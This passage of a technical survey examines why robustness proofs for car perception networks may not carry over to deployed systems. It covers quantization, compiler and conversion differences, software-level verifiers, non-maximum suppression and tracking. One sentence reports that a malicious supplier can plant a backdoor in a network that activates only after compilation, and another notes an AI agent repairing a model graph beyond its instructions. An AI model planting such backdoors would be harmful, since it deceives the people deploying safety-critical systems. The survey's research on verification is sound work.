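| 3 | 1.4 | 8.5 | 94 ms | 422 ms |
| 6 | 4.7 | 14.9 | 170 ms | 485 ms |
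| 13 | 111.9 | 74.0 | 413 ms | 611 ms |
| 19 | 326.5 | 194.4 | 541 ms | 641 ms |
| 26 | 705.6 | 435.0 | 691 ms | 660 ms |

At the two smallest radii, the zonotopes narrow the bounds by about 70 to 85%. Much of that gain comes from the 6-bit networks. At radius 6, the zonotope bounds for these networks are 5.1 wide, compared with 34.3 for the older method. At 8 bits, the format common in cars, the widths are 5.1 and 7.6, an improvement of about a third. At 10 bits, the older method is slightly tighter. The comparison leaves out QEBVerif's solver, which is slower but can prove tighter bounds.

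From radius 13 upwards, the older method gives narrower bounds, though neither result looks useful, since even a width of 74 would require an enormous margin. At radius 19, the zonotope bounds change by less than 0.3% between 6 and 10 bits, so almost all of their width comes from approximating two networks over a wide range of inputs, and finer quantization would not help. Splitting the range into smaller pieces might help, but the number of pieces grows quickly with the number of input values, and an image has thousands.

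### How hard the problem is in theory

*The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) shows that verifying a quantized network is NP-complete for the usual specifications, which put linear limits on inputs and scores. The same is true in exact arithmetic. In both cases, a counterexample is quick to check but may take very long to find. Quantized networks have a reputation for being harder to verify than real-valued ones, partly because of a 2021 result by Henzinger and colleagues, but the 2026 paper shows that many readers drew too much from that result.

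PSPACE, the harder class in the 2021 result, includes problems that can be solved with a reasonable amount of memory but may take an astronomical amount of time. It applies when the specification refers to individual bits and the number of bits is part of the question. If the network is already quantized, verification is NP-complete even when the specification refers to individual bits. The exact difficulty is still unknown for a floating-point format whose size is part of the question. The type of network also matters. *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete* (2025) reports the harder class for networks that process graphs.

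Worst-case theory thus gives no reason why verifiers for ordinary 8-bit networks should fall behind those for real-valued ones as networks grow, though it does not guarantee that they will be fast. In practice they do lag behind, and Huang and colleagues point out that verification has proved even harder to scale to networks with 1-bit weights and activations than to real-valued ones. Real-valued verifiers have been in development longer, and they can use smooth approximations that fit the step functions of quantized networks poorly.

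### When integer arithmetic is exactly reproducible

Integer sums are exact if the accumulator, the register that holds the running total, is wide enough. Giacobbe and colleagues calculate that a sum of products of two B-bit numbers needs 2B bits, plus one more each time the number of products doubles. A neuron that adds 4,608 products of 8-bit numbers needs 29 bits, so a 32-bit accumulator gives the same total in whatever order the products are added. A 16-bit accumulator can overflow after two products.

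The effect of overflow depends on the chip. If the total wraps around from the largest number to the smallest, the result may be wrong, but it is the same for every order of addition. If the chip instead holds the total at the largest number, the order can again change the result. With a range from −128 to 127, (100 + 100) − 100 gives 27, while 100 + (100 − 100) gives 100.

Programs can also differ in how they multiply by the factor M, which is not a whole number. One may use floating point and another an integer multiplication followed by a shift, and the two can round to different integers when the result is near the halfway point between them. Rounding rules also differ. Giacobbe and colleagues drop the fraction, so 2.7 becomes 2. EQV's constraints round 2.5 up to 3, while Debbas and colleagues round it to the even number 2. In the format from −6 to 6, one integer step is 0.047, so a verifier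 with the wrong rule can be off by far more than any float32 error. Many networks also keep some layers in floating point, often the last ones, and the problems of the previous section apply to those layers.

Engineers often test quantization by simulating it in floating point, but the simulated network can behave differently from the compiled one. *ProCerDCL* compared simulated 8-bit networks with real ones built by Nvidia's TensorRT compiler, using random samples to estimate how large a change to each input the networks tolerate. The average tolerances were close, at 10.6 simulated and 9.5 real in one configuration, and 24.4 and 26.0 in another, but the correlations across individual inputs were only 0.82 and 0.76. A simulation that is accurate on average may therefore still be wrong about a particular image.

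## Model conversion, compilers and generated code

Quantization is only one of the changes made to a network between training and use in a car. Engineers usually train the network in a Python library such as PyTorch. A converter then exports it as a graph of operations, and a compiler turns the graph into a program for the car's chip. The verifier reads the exported graph, after conversion but before compilation.

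### From the trained model to machine code

| Step | What the software does | What may change |
|---|---|---|
| Export | Writes the network as a graph, usually in the ONNX format | The function itself, if the exporter misses a branch or two tools define an operation differently |
| Graph optimization | Replaces groups of operations with cheaper equivalents | Rounding, or the function itself if a replacement rule is wrong |
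| Operator fusion | Merges neighbouring operations to avoid storing the results in between | Rounding of intermediate results |
| Kernel selection | Chooses a program for each operation | The algorithm, the order of additions and sometimes the number format |
| Code generation | Produces machine instructions | The points at which the processor rounds |

Some exporters run the network once and record the operations. George and colleagues warn that such a recording can miss branches the network would take on other inputs. The definitions of these operations also change. *Analysis of Failures and Risks in Deep Learning Model Converters* (2023) reports that ONNX had gone through 18 sets of definitions, with 149 additions and 217 updates.

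*Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of fusion. The example network computes ((0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1)/√1.0, which the compiler TVM simplifies to 0.1x + 0.2. The two formulas are equal in exact arithmetic, but in single precision 0.3 − 0.1 gives 0.20000002. If the compiler stores that value, the result for x = 2 changes from 0.40000001 to 0.40000004.

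The software may compute a convolution with a plain loop, a matrix multiplication, Winograd's method or a Fourier transform. Cordeiro and colleagues note that engineers can fix the method in PyTorch and Keras but not in ONNX Runtime, a common program for running ONNX graphs.

An engineer or an AI agent may also have to repair the model during conversion. In *From PyTorch to the NPU* (2026), a half-precision converter gave several outputs in a graph the same name. The AI agent renamed them and re-sorted the graph, although its instructions did not cover this error. In another test, the target chip's software did not support one operation in a detector and split the graph into six parts. If an engineer verified the graph before such edits, the proof applies to an earlier version.

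### Three levels of agreement

Let m be the model as it runs in the training software, and r the compiled program. Chen and colleagues define three levels of agreement between them:

- Identical outputs: m(x) = r(x) for every input x.
- Identical decisions: m and r give the highest score to the same class for every input x.
- Identical decisions on tested inputs: m and r choose the same class for every x in a finite test set.

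A proof that m's class stays constant in a norm ball carries over to r if m and r choose the same class for every input. This is not enough for the stop-sign proof, which requires a confidence above 0.5, because two programs can choose the same class with different confidences. Neither proof carries over just because m and r agree on the tested inputs.

Chen and colleagues compiled three image classifiers with PyTorch's compiler, TVM and ONNX Runtime, each for a CPU and a GPU. In all 18 combinations, the outputs on 100 random test images differed from the original models' by about 10^−12 to 10^−6, but every decision stayed the same. They then searched for images on which compilation changes the decisions of the 100 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, starting from ordinary photographs and adjusting them until the two highest scores were almost equal. They found such images for 31 of the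 100 models.

These results are compatible because a tiny deviation matters only when the two highest scores are nearly tied. If compilation changes each score by at most 10^−6, it can change the decision only where the margin is 2 × 10^−6 or less. If the margins of ordinary images were spread evenly between 0 and 10, about one image in five million would have such a small margin, so a sample of 100 would almost certainly contain none. But if someone gradually turns a photograph of a cat into one of a dog, the highest-scoring class has to change at some point, and the margin there is close to zero. A search can aim for that point directly. Whether compilation changes the decision there depends on the direction of the rounding errors, which may be why the search failed for the other 69 models.

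Under the rule γ > 2δ, a proved margin of 0.001 would exclude such near-ties from a norm ball if the deviations were guaranteed to stay near 10^−6. Chen and colleagues also showed that a malicious supplier can prepare a network that behaves normally until an unmodified compiler processes it.

### Larger tests of conversion

If converting a model changes none of its decisions on 100 test images, the true rate of changed decisions could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. Rane (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, tested each of four image classifiers on 7,854 images and a language model on 1,938 sentences. None of the 34 conversions that kept strict float32 arithmetic changed a decision, although scores differed by up to 0.0045. For each image classifier, this limits the rate of changed decisions to about 0.04%, at the same confidence level.

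Default settings can undermine this result. By default, Nvidia's TensorRT compiler permits TF32, a format with 11 significant binary digits instead of float32's 24. With this setting, it changed between one and nine decisions per image classifier, though an engineer might believe the network still ran in float32.

Conversion to 8-bit integers had a much larger effect. ONNX Runtime's 8-bit version of the classifier ResNet-50 changed 4.07% of decisions, but accuracy fell by only 0.15 percentage points because the 102 errors it corrected nearly offset the 114 it introduced. Two 8-bit versions that differed only in their calibration images disagreed on 3.44% of the test images.

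Rane also proposes a better test. Before any conversion, he picked the 200 images with the smallest margins from a pool of 2,000 training images. A converted classifier fails if it changes the decision on any of them. The test caught all 40 versions that changed at least 0.5% of decisions in the main test, and it passed all 27 float32 conversions that changed none. One 8-bit ResNet-50 changed 51 decisions on these images, compared with 10 on 200 random ones. Agreement on these images is more informative than agreement on random ones, but it cannot establish agreement on all inputs.

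### The implementation gap

Cordeiro and colleagues give two reasons for the implementation gap between the verified graph and the program that runs. First, conversion to ONNX is largely manual and has no correctness proof, so the graph may be a faulty copy of the trained network. Second, even if the copy is correct, ONNX does not specify the order of additions, the algorithm for a convolution or the exact rounding of functions such as exp. Many programs with slightly different outputs therefore match the same graph, and a proof about the graph does not account for these differences.

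This argument is logically sound, but the measurements cited to support it are weak evidence of its practical importance. One is a 2.9% difference in accuracy between repeats of the same training run on different platforms, which concerns training rather than conversion. The other is a 6% difference from the phone experiments by Cidon and colleagues, which include the effects of cameras and image processing. Rane's float32 tests isolate conversion much better, and they suggest that the gap is small when rounding is its only cause.

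Faulty conversion is more serious because the resulting error can be any size. Suppose a converter pads the borders of an image with zeros where the original network repeats the edge pixels. George and colleagues point out that a certificate for the wrong padding is still valid, but for a different computation. Rane cites a survey by Jajal and colleagues in which a third of reported ONNX converter failures produced incorrect models. Comparing the original and converted networks' scores on a few hundred stored images would probably expose most such faults, but not those that affect only rare inputs.

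### Verifying the network as C code

Verifying the program instead of the graph would narrow the gap. Tools such as onnx2c turn an ONNX graph into plain C, where the order of the additions is explicit. An engineer adds conditions on the inputs and outputs, and a general-purpose software verifier, which models the rounding of each operation, searches for an execution where the inputs meet their condition but the outputs do not.

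Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, show why this detail matters with SoftSign, a function that some networks apply to each neuron:

SoftSign(x) = x / (|x| + 1).

In exact arithmetic, SoftSign(x) = x/(1 + |x|) never decreases as x increases. In float32, however, SoftSign(15) is 0.9375 and SoftSign(15.00000286) is 0.93749994. Adding 1 takes the denominator above 16, where neighbouring float32 numbers are twice as far apart. The denominator rounds up to about 16.0000038, so it grows by more than the numerator. A verifier that works in real arithmetic would prove that SoftSign never decreases, which is false for the float32 program.

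The team built NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a collection of 912 C programs, to test how well software verifiers handle such code. The programs range from single functions to complete networks with up to 170,000 parameters. The stated property holds in 450 of them and fails in the other 462. The team established most of these answers by trying every float32 input, constructing networks with a known answer or running a counterexample. For 125 of the programs where the property holds, it had to rely on verifiers that use real arithmetic. Each of the eight software verifiers tested had 15 minutes of processor time per program.

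| Tool | Correct | Wrong | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 10 | 853 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 903 |

Overall, 11% of the verdicts were correct, 3% were wrong and 86% were missing. The wrong verdicts from CBMC, Pinaka and UAutomizer were all false alarms, which waste an engineer's time but do not hide a danger. PeSCo's ten wrong verdicts were all false proofs of safety, and it declared only 34 programs safe in total.

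The tools gave correct answers for an average of 42% of the programs with a single layer, but for less than 10% in every category of complete networks. In one category, ESBMC proved properties only for networks with layers four neurons wide, which have at most 77 parameters. Another 331 programs came from the neural network verification competition, with networks of 64 to 512 neurons. CBMC answered 80 of them correctly, and the other seven tools answered none correctly. Verifiers that ignore rounding can handle more than a million neurons for some properties.

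Mathematical functions such as exp and tanh cause further trouble because their exact results depend on the implementation of C's standard library. When the team supplied the source code of one such implementation, CBMC and Pinaka no longer gave most of their wrong verdicts and still gave almost all of their correct ones. CPAChecker and PeSCo gave more verdicts than before, but most of them were wrong.

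Progress has also been uneven. ESBMC's 2024 version gave 162 correct verdicts, the 2025 version gave 231 correct and ten wrong, and the 2026 version gave 114 correct and none wrong. These tools can help check an activation function or a small layer, but they are far from being able to check a car's detector.

### Code that engineers can trace

The aviation industry is drafting guidance, ED-324, on how to move a trained network onto an aircraft's computer. *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (2023) describes its aim as exact reproduction of the network's behaviour. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, regard bit-for-bit agreement as a very hard requirement. They distinguish four levels of detail in the description of a network:

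- SL0 gives the mathematical formulas.
- SL1 adds the number format and the treatment of overflow.
- SL2 adds the order of all operations and the approximations for functions such as tanh.
- SL3 adds the processor's behaviour, such as whether it rounds once or twice when it multiplies and then adds.

ONNX provides SL0, with some details missing, but does not reach SL1. Most robustness proofs are also at SL0, but the behaviour of the program in the car is fully determined only at SL3.

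Valot and colleagues let the embedded program deviate from the original network within an error budget, rather than requiring exact reproduction. One of their networks estimates an aircraft's weight. Its R², a measure of fit, is 0.841 and must be at least 0.83. From this they calculate that no output of the embedded program may deviate from the original by more than 0.008. On 4,288 test samples, C code on an embedded processor deviated by at most 7 × 10^−7. In tests on a server, half precision also stayed within the budget, with a deviation of 0.003, but 12-bit integers exceeded it, with a deviation of 0.02.

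This budget protects average quality on a data set, but a robustness proof needs a limit that holds for every input in the norm ball. The team leaves proving its limit to future research.

One of the code generators they tested, ACETONE, writes C code layer by layer, which makes it easier to trace each piece of code back to the network. Engineers can also calculate an upper limit on the code's running time. The original version used a single core. *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures* (Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues, 2026) divides the layers among several cores according to a fixed schedule. The code for each layer stays the same, so the number of cores should not affect the order of additions within it. Because aviation is not yet ready for dedicated accelerators, the extension targets small and medium-sized networks on ordinary processors, and a car that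 depends on a GPU cannot use its code directly.

Engineers could instead specify the arithmetic so completely that every chip gives the same result. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) describes an engine that produced bit-identical language-model scores on ARM and x86-64 processors. In an image test, the engine selected the same 65,536-pixel mask as a floating-point version, although the raw scores differed by up to 0.049. With such an engine, engineers would need to verify only one r, instead of one for each type of chip.

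### Machine-checked steps and what remains trusted

Researchers have also begun to prove individual compilation steps correct. *TensorRight* (2025) verifies the rules the XLA compiler uses to rewrite graphs. *Axon* (2026) adapts TensorRight's method to check, for example, whether two neighbouring operations can swap places. One of these checks uses the law a(b + c) = ab + ac, which holds for real numbers but not always for floating-point numbers, so the proof rules out a wrong formula but not a change in rounding.

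The compiler later translates operations into commands for an accelerator. Gaonkar, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of Compiler-to-Accelerator Mappings for Machine Learning Accelerators*, prove that such commands compute the same result as the compiler's code. In their hardest case, a single layer on the open-source accelerator FlexASR, the proof covers 29 loops, nested up to seven deep. A person has to align the loops of the two programs and describe how the accelerator arranges data in memory before an automatic solver can finish the proof.

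For ordinary processors, *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025) describes a compiler with a proof that the machine code behaves exactly like the source program, as long as the program has enough stack memory. Pancake is a language for device drivers rather than neural networks, but the proof shows that developers don't always have to assume a compiler is correct.

George and colleagues avoid the export step by running and verifying the same graph inside the proof assistant Lean, but so far this approach can prove less. Of 30 robustness specifications for handwritten digits, their Lean checker confirmed 6, while an external solver reported bounds sufficient for 13. The checker also calculated in floating-point numbers, which Lean's core cannot reason about.

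| Approach | What it checks | What engineers still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Software verifiers | C code with an explicit order of operations | The verifier, the C compiler, the mathematics library and the processor |
| Valot and colleagues | Agreement within a budget on test samples | Behaviour on all other inputs |
| *TensorRight* and *Axon* | Changes to the graph or to instructions | Rounding, drivers and hardware |
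| Gaonkar and colleagues | Commands for an accelerator | The rest of the compiler, the driver and the match between the chip and its formal model |
| *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* | Translation from source to machine code | The formal model of the processor |
| George and colleagues | Properties of the graph | GPU kernels, vendor libraries, drivers and hardware arithmetic |

These proofs do not yet combine into a single proof for a camera network on a car's chip, because they cover different languages, compilers and processors. None of them covers the GPU kernels that do most of the arithmetic in many systems. A manufacturer can test those kernels by running the finished program on the car's chip and comparing its scores with those of the verified graph, using both ordinary images and images with small margins.

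## Box filtering after the detector

Even if the compiled network matches the verified graph exactly, ordinary software still has to reduce its hundreds or thousands of overlapping boxes to one box per object. Most proofs about detectors end before this step. The software is short and easy to read, unlike the network, but it makes yes-or-no decisions, so a tiny change in its input can add or remove an object.

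### From raw numbers to objects

One-stage detectors such as YOLO predict boxes directly, while two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions and then classify and refine them. Both produce many candidate boxes and filter them with non-maximum suppression (NMS), as *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) explains. The cut-down YOLOv2 detector from the verification competition divides its image into 13 by 13 cells and predicts five boxes for each, 845 in total. Each box has 25 numbers: four for position and size, one for confidence and 20 for the classes.

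The software first decodes these numbers into coordinates. Some detectors output the logarithm of an object's length and width. One is PIXOR, a lidar detector that *Safety-Aware Hardening of 3D Object Detection Neural Network Systems* (Cheng, 2020) adapts for safety. For these detectors, decoding turns a fixed error in the logarithm into a percentage error in the object's size. In the 8-bit format from −6 to 6, rounding can change the logarithm by 0.024, which makes a 4.5-metre car about 11 centimetres longer or shorter.

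Next, the software discards every box with a score below a threshold and runs NMS on the rest:

1. Sort the boxes by score.
2. Keep the box with the highest score and take it off the list.
3. Delete every box of the same class whose intersection over union (IoU) with the kept box reaches a second threshold.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the list is empty.

The IoU of two boxes is the area they share divided by the total area they cover. *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline* (Liu, Chi and colleagues, 2026) uses common thresholds of 0.25 for the score and 0.45 for the IoU. It also describes the result of NMS by three conditions. Every kept box reaches the score threshold, and no two kept boxes of the same class have an IoU of 0.45 or more. For each deleted box that reached the score threshold, NMS keeps a box of the same class that scores at least as high and has an IoU of at least 0.45 with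 the deleted one.

### When one pixel adds or removes an object

Take two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels, one of them d pixels to the right of the other. They share 100 × (100 − d) pixels and together cover 100 × (100 + d), so

IoU = (100 − d)/(100 + d).

At d = 37 the IoU is 0.460, and NMS deletes the box with the lower score. At d = 38 the IoU is 0.449, and NMS keeps both boxes.

At 37 pixels, the filter removes one of the two boxes. That is right if both show the same car, but if they show two pedestrians, one partly behind the other, the second pedestrian disappears from the output, even if the network gave that box a score of 0.95. At 38 pixels, the filter keeps both boxes, which is right for the pedestrians, but in the case of the car, the tracker receives a second car that does not exist, and the planner may brake for it. A higher IoU threshold would keep more real neighbours but also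 more duplicates. *Learned Non-Maximum Suppression for 3D Object Detection* (2026) criticises fixed thresholds because they do not account for how densely objects stand and how much they hide each other, and proposes a trained filter instead. That would replace a few lines of known code with another learned component to verify.

The order of the scores can also change how many objects NMS reports. Suppose boxes A, B and C lie at offsets of 0, 30 and 60 pixels, with scores of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.70. The IoU is 0.54 between neighbours and 0.25 between A and C. NMS keeps A, deletes B and keeps C, so it reports two objects. If B's score rises to 0.81 and no box moves, NMS keeps B, deletes A and C, and reports one object.

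The deployed network's rounding errors can cause such a swap. If they change each score by up to δ, the order of two boxes is certain only when their scores differ by more than 2δ. Low-precision scores can also tie. In a format that stores scores as multiples of 1/255, both 0.800 and 0.801 become 204/255, and the boxes' order then depends on how the sorting program breaks ties.

For a worst-case guarantee, a verifier has to consider every box order and overlap that can occur in the norm ball, and 845 boxes form about 357,000 pairs. *LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026) gives NMS as one reason why guarantees for detectors are difficult. Its design limits how fast a detector's class scores can change with the image, but leaves the box coordinates, the score threshold and NMS unchanged and offers no certificate. Combined with adversarial training, the design improved mean average precision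 by up to 15 points under attacks not included in the training.

### What the YOLO benchmark implies after NMS

The competition's YOLO property requires only that at least one of the 845 raw boxes still predicts the object with enough confidence. For the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues describe the same network and the same property on raw output tensors. They list the benchmark in the regular track, which requires votes from at least half of the participants, and it now also comes in the VNN-LIB 2.0 format.

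Suppose a proof shows that the network always produces a raw box B with the label "pedestrian" and a score above the car's own score threshold. The final output then always includes a "pedestrian" box, because NMS deletes B only if it keeps another "pedestrian" box with at least the same score. This holds only if NMS compares boxes within each class. Some programs compare boxes across classes, so a "cyclist" box could cause NMS to delete the only "pedestrian" box.

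The location is much less certain. If the true box is 100 by 100 pixels and B lies 10 pixels to its right, their IoU is 0.82. Suppose a higher-scoring box D lies another 37 pixels to the right. D has an IoU of 0.46 with B, so NMS deletes B and keeps D. But D's IoU with the true box is 0.36, below the 0.5 that evaluations commonly require. D may even be the correct box for a second pedestrian, and then the pedestrian covered by the proof is missing from the output. The property also permits any number of boxes for objects that do not exist.

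The benchmark's network is also unusually easy to verify. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the benchmark, replaced the main part of YOLOv2 with a much smaller network and used adversarial training. The benchmark's 61 proofs from 2025 are therefore weak evidence about ordinary detectors. Liu and colleagues estimate that even basic bound propagation may need more than 5,000 gigabytes of memory for a full YOLO network with 640-by-640-pixel images.

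### Worst-case bounds on a single box

A more useful property would require a minimum IoU between the predicted box and the true one. In *Verification for Object Detection*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024) prove this for a small network that detects runways. Their method, first called IBP IoU and later VerifIoU, takes the intervals that an existing verifier computes for the box's four coordinates and finds the lowest IoU that any box within them can have. The same Airbus and ONERA group later developed the rotation certificates described above.

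The simplest way to bound the IoU is to bound each operation in its formula separately. Suppose the true box is 100 by 100 pixels and each predicted edge can be off by up to 8 pixels. The smallest possible intersection is 84 × 84 = 7,056 pixels, and the largest possible predicted box is 116 × 116 = 13,456 pixels. Combining these gives a union of 10,000 + 13,456 − 7,056 = 16,400 pixels and an IoU of 0.43. This bound is too pessimistic because no single box has both the smallest intersection and the largest area.

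VerifIoU avoids the problem because the IoU can only rise when one edge moves towards its true position, wherever the other three are. The lowest IoU therefore occurs when every edge is at one end of its interval, which leaves 16 boxes to check. In the example, the 84-by-84 box has the lowest IoU, 0.71. The table shows how much this helped on synthetic images of a runway in Reykjavík, measured by the share of boxes with a proved IoU of at least 0.5 when the verifier CROWN supplied the intervals.

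| Change to the image | Largest size of the change | Each operation bounded separately | VerifIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.0004 | 25.0% | 97.2% |
| Noise | 0.0006 | 2.8% | 75.0% |
| Noise | 0.0008 | 0% | 27.8% |
| Brightness | 0.004 | 77.8% | 94.4% |
| Brightness | 0.006 | 38.9% | 86.1% |
| Brightness | 0.008 | 11.1% | 66.7% |
| Contrast | 0.01 | 69.1% | 82.5% |
| Contrast | 0.02 | 32.0% | 58.8% |
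| Contrast | 0.03 | 13.4% | 38.1% |

The changes are very small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, noise of 0.0004 is about a tenth of one brightness level. For a network that receives whole levels, the ball then contains only the original image. The largest brightness change is two levels.

The detector was least stable when the aircraft was far away. In one distant view, a brightness change of 0.002 lowered the guaranteed IoU to 0.34. An error of a given size lowers IoU more for a small box than for a large one. If each edge can be off by 8 pixels, the guaranteed IoU is 0.71 for a box 100 pixels wide but only 0.22 for one 30 pixels wide.

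In a landing system, a second network would look for the runway's corners in the part of the image inside the box. Cohen and colleagues combine their result with an earlier proof for such a network. The box detector tolerated noise of 2 × 10^−4 on all images and the corner network only 10^−8, so they use 10^−8 as the limit for both. They call this combination naive. It ignores that noise can also move the box and so change which part of the image the second network receives.

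VerifIoU's worst-case guarantee does not cover NMS. The runway detector outputs exactly one box, so there is nothing to filter, and Cohen and colleagues leave NMS and YOLO to future work. According to Liu and colleagues, VerifIoU and a similar method by Elboher and colleagues can handle only networks with two or three convolutional layers.

### Guarantees that include NMS

Median smoothing, which Chiang and colleagues introduced for detectors in 2020 and *COMMIT* also uses, includes NMS without having to analyse it, because every noisy copy of the image goes through the complete detector before the software takes the median of each box coordinate. If the noise has standard deviation σ and someone changes the image by a Euclidean length of at most ε, the new median lies between two percentiles of the original outputs,

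Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ).

For ε = σ/2, these are the 31st and 69th percentiles. If the 31st percentile of a box's left edge is 200 pixels and the 69th is 206, the median stays between 200 and 206 under every such change.

NMS makes the medians harder to define. It may return three boxes for one noisy copy and four for the next, so the software must first match boxes across copies. As with other forms of smoothing, the guarantee covers the worst change in the ball, but it is statistical and applies only to the smoothed detector. With 1,000 copies per image, as in *COMMIT*, processing 30 frames a second would require 30,000 detector runs a second.

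Liu and colleagues leave the detector unchanged and analyse NMS explicitly. They want to rule out object disappearance, which occurs when no final box has both the right class and a sufficient IoU with the true box. Their method first runs the network on random images from the norm ball and uses the results to estimate a range for every raw output. A solver then looks for a raw box that meets two conditions throughout these ranges:

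- It has the right class, a high enough score and a sufficient IoU with the true box.
- Every box that could delete it also has a sufficient IoU with the true box.

If such a box exists, NMS always leaves a correct box, either this one or one that replaced it. The second condition excludes the earlier case in which D replaced B. If the solver finds outputs for which the object disappears, the method estimates how close the network's outputs can come to them. If the network seems unable to produce them, the method removes them from the ranges and tries again.

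The analysis of NMS covers every output in the ranges, but the ranges come from samples, so the overall guarantee is statistical. With 37,000 samples, the method can establish with 98% confidence that at most 2% of random changes make the object disappear. Liu and colleagues tested eight YOLO models on 100 photographs with more than 520 objects, allowing changes of one or two brightness levels per pixel. They compared the results with those from a million random changes. The method verified 85% to 97% of the detections that were robust in this comparison, and at least 98.6% of the detections it verified were also robust in the comparison.

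A much simpler test gives the same guarantee. If an engineer runs the complete detector on 194 random changes and the detector finds the object every time, the engineer can be 98% confident that at most 2% of such changes make the object disappear, because 0.98^194 is just below 0.02. The solver also checks combinations of outputs that did not occur in the samples, but the stated guarantee does not reflect this. Neither approach protects against a deliberately chosen change. On average, the certified IoU differed by 0.39 to 0.53 from the lowest IoU that a direct attack achieved, depending on the model and settings.

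Conformal prediction drops the norm ball and uses errors on labelled images to correct the detector's output. Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, treat NMS as part of the detector. They then set a confidence threshold, a margin around each box and a set of possible labels for each object. The underlying method chooses the smallest setting λ, such as the width of the margin, for which

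(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

Here Lᵢ(λ) is the loss on calibration image i, B is the largest possible loss and α is the permitted average loss. Suppose there are 999 calibration images, α is 5%, and the loss is 1 if part of a true box lies outside the enlarged predicted box and 0 otherwise. The chosen margin may then fail on at most 49 calibration images. The expected failure rate on a new image is at most 5%, however large or complicated the network is.

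This guarantee requires the new image to come from the same distribution as the calibration images and to be independent of them. Images from dry days therefore do not support a guarantee for fog, and successive video frames are not independent. The 5% is also an average, so the failures could all involve pedestrians at night. The confidence threshold is applied after NMS, so lowering it cannot bring back a neighbour that NMS has deleted, although a wide margin around the remaining box might still cover the neighbour.

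### Changing the filter

Engineers can also choose a filter that preserves what they have proved about the raw boxes. Cheng proposes non-max-inclusion for the area close to the vehicle, where a missed object is most dangerous. Like NMS, it starts with the highest-scoring box and finds the boxes that overlap it strongly. It then draws one large box around the whole group, whereas NMS would delete the overlapping boxes. It repeats the process with the remaining boxes.

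Every raw box above the score threshold ends up inside a final box. If a worst-case proof shows that some raw box above the threshold always contains the object, then some final box always contains it too, and there is no need to analyze overlaps or sorting. In the example with two 100-pixel boxes, an offset of 37 pixels produces one box 137 pixels wide, and an offset of 38 produces two boxes that together cover 138 pixels. A planner that only avoids occupied space gets almost the same information in both cases.

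The network still has to provide the raw box. Cheng trains it to keep predictions in the critical area within a fixed tolerance of the true box, even under perturbation, and then derives the buffer the planner needs to cover that tolerance. The training guarantee applies only to the training data, and only if the special training loss reaches zero.

Larger boxes are safer for avoiding obstacles but can cause errors elsewhere. If a car estimates the distance to a stop sign from the width of its box, a box 37% too wide makes a sign 39 metres away seem about 28 metres away, and the car stops about 10 metres early. Cheng treats false detections as a performance issue for automated driving, but notes that they can be dangerous in driver assistance, because unnecessary emergency braking can cause a rear-end collision.

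Another option is a detector that does not need NMS. DETR and related transformer-based detectors learn to produce a single box per object. During training, a matching step assigns each true object to exactly one prediction, and the network learns to give the other predictions low scores. An engineer can then state a property directly on the final boxes, without the sorting and pairwise comparisons of NMS. But these detectors only learn to avoid duplicates, whereas NMS guarantees for every input that no two kept boxes of the same class overlap too much. An engineer who relies on there being no duplicates would have to prove that separately.

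The score threshold also remains in detectors that run without NMS. Andéol and colleagues count DETR among the detectors that output many boxes with confidence scores and select among them with a threshold. Ultralytics' documentation for YOLO26, a recent version designed to run without NMS, lists a confidence score for every box. A fixed threshold is easier to include in a proof than NMS, since a margin of δ is enough to cover the deployed network's deviation. But an object can still disappear. As the view changes, the box for a sign may move from one of the network's output slots to another. If both slots score 0.45 during the change and the threshold is 0.5, the sign is missing from that frame. Whether one missed detection matters depends on the tracker.

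## Tracking and filtering over time

A car's planner acts on tracks rather than single detections. A track holds an object's identity, position and velocity, built up over many frames. Tracking can fill in a missed detection, so an error in one frame often has no effect on the car. But it can also turn a few small errors into a wrong velocity, or lose the motion of an object even though the sensors detect it continuously.

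### From detections to tracks

Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, describe tracking by detection, the dominant approach in automated driving. For every frame, the tracker does the following:

1. It predicts where each tracked object should be now, based on the object's last position and velocity.
2. It matches the new boxes to the predicted ones, usually by how much they overlap.
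3. It corrects each track that has a matching box.
4. It creates tracks for objects that keep appearing and deletes tracks that have gone too long without a match.

Most trackers use a Kalman filter for the prediction and the correction. The filter keeps an estimate together with a variance, a measure of how uncertain the estimate is. For a single quantity, such as the distance to a car, the correction is

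new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction), with K = P/(P + M),

where P is the variance of the prediction and M that of the measurement. If the filter predicts 60 metres with P = 1 and the detector's box implies 63 metres with M = 3, then K is 0.25 and the new estimate is 60.75 metres. The variance falls to (1 − K) × P = 0.75. The full filter does the same with matrices, so that a correction to the position also corrects the velocity. If no box matches, the filter skips the correction and P grows.

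Some trackers accept a box only if it lies within a gate around the prediction. With a gate of two standard deviations, the tracker in the example accepts boxes up to 2 × √(1 + 3) = 4 metres from the prediction. If a series of misses raises P from 1 to 13, the gate widens to 8 metres, and the tracker may accept a neighbouring car's box instead.

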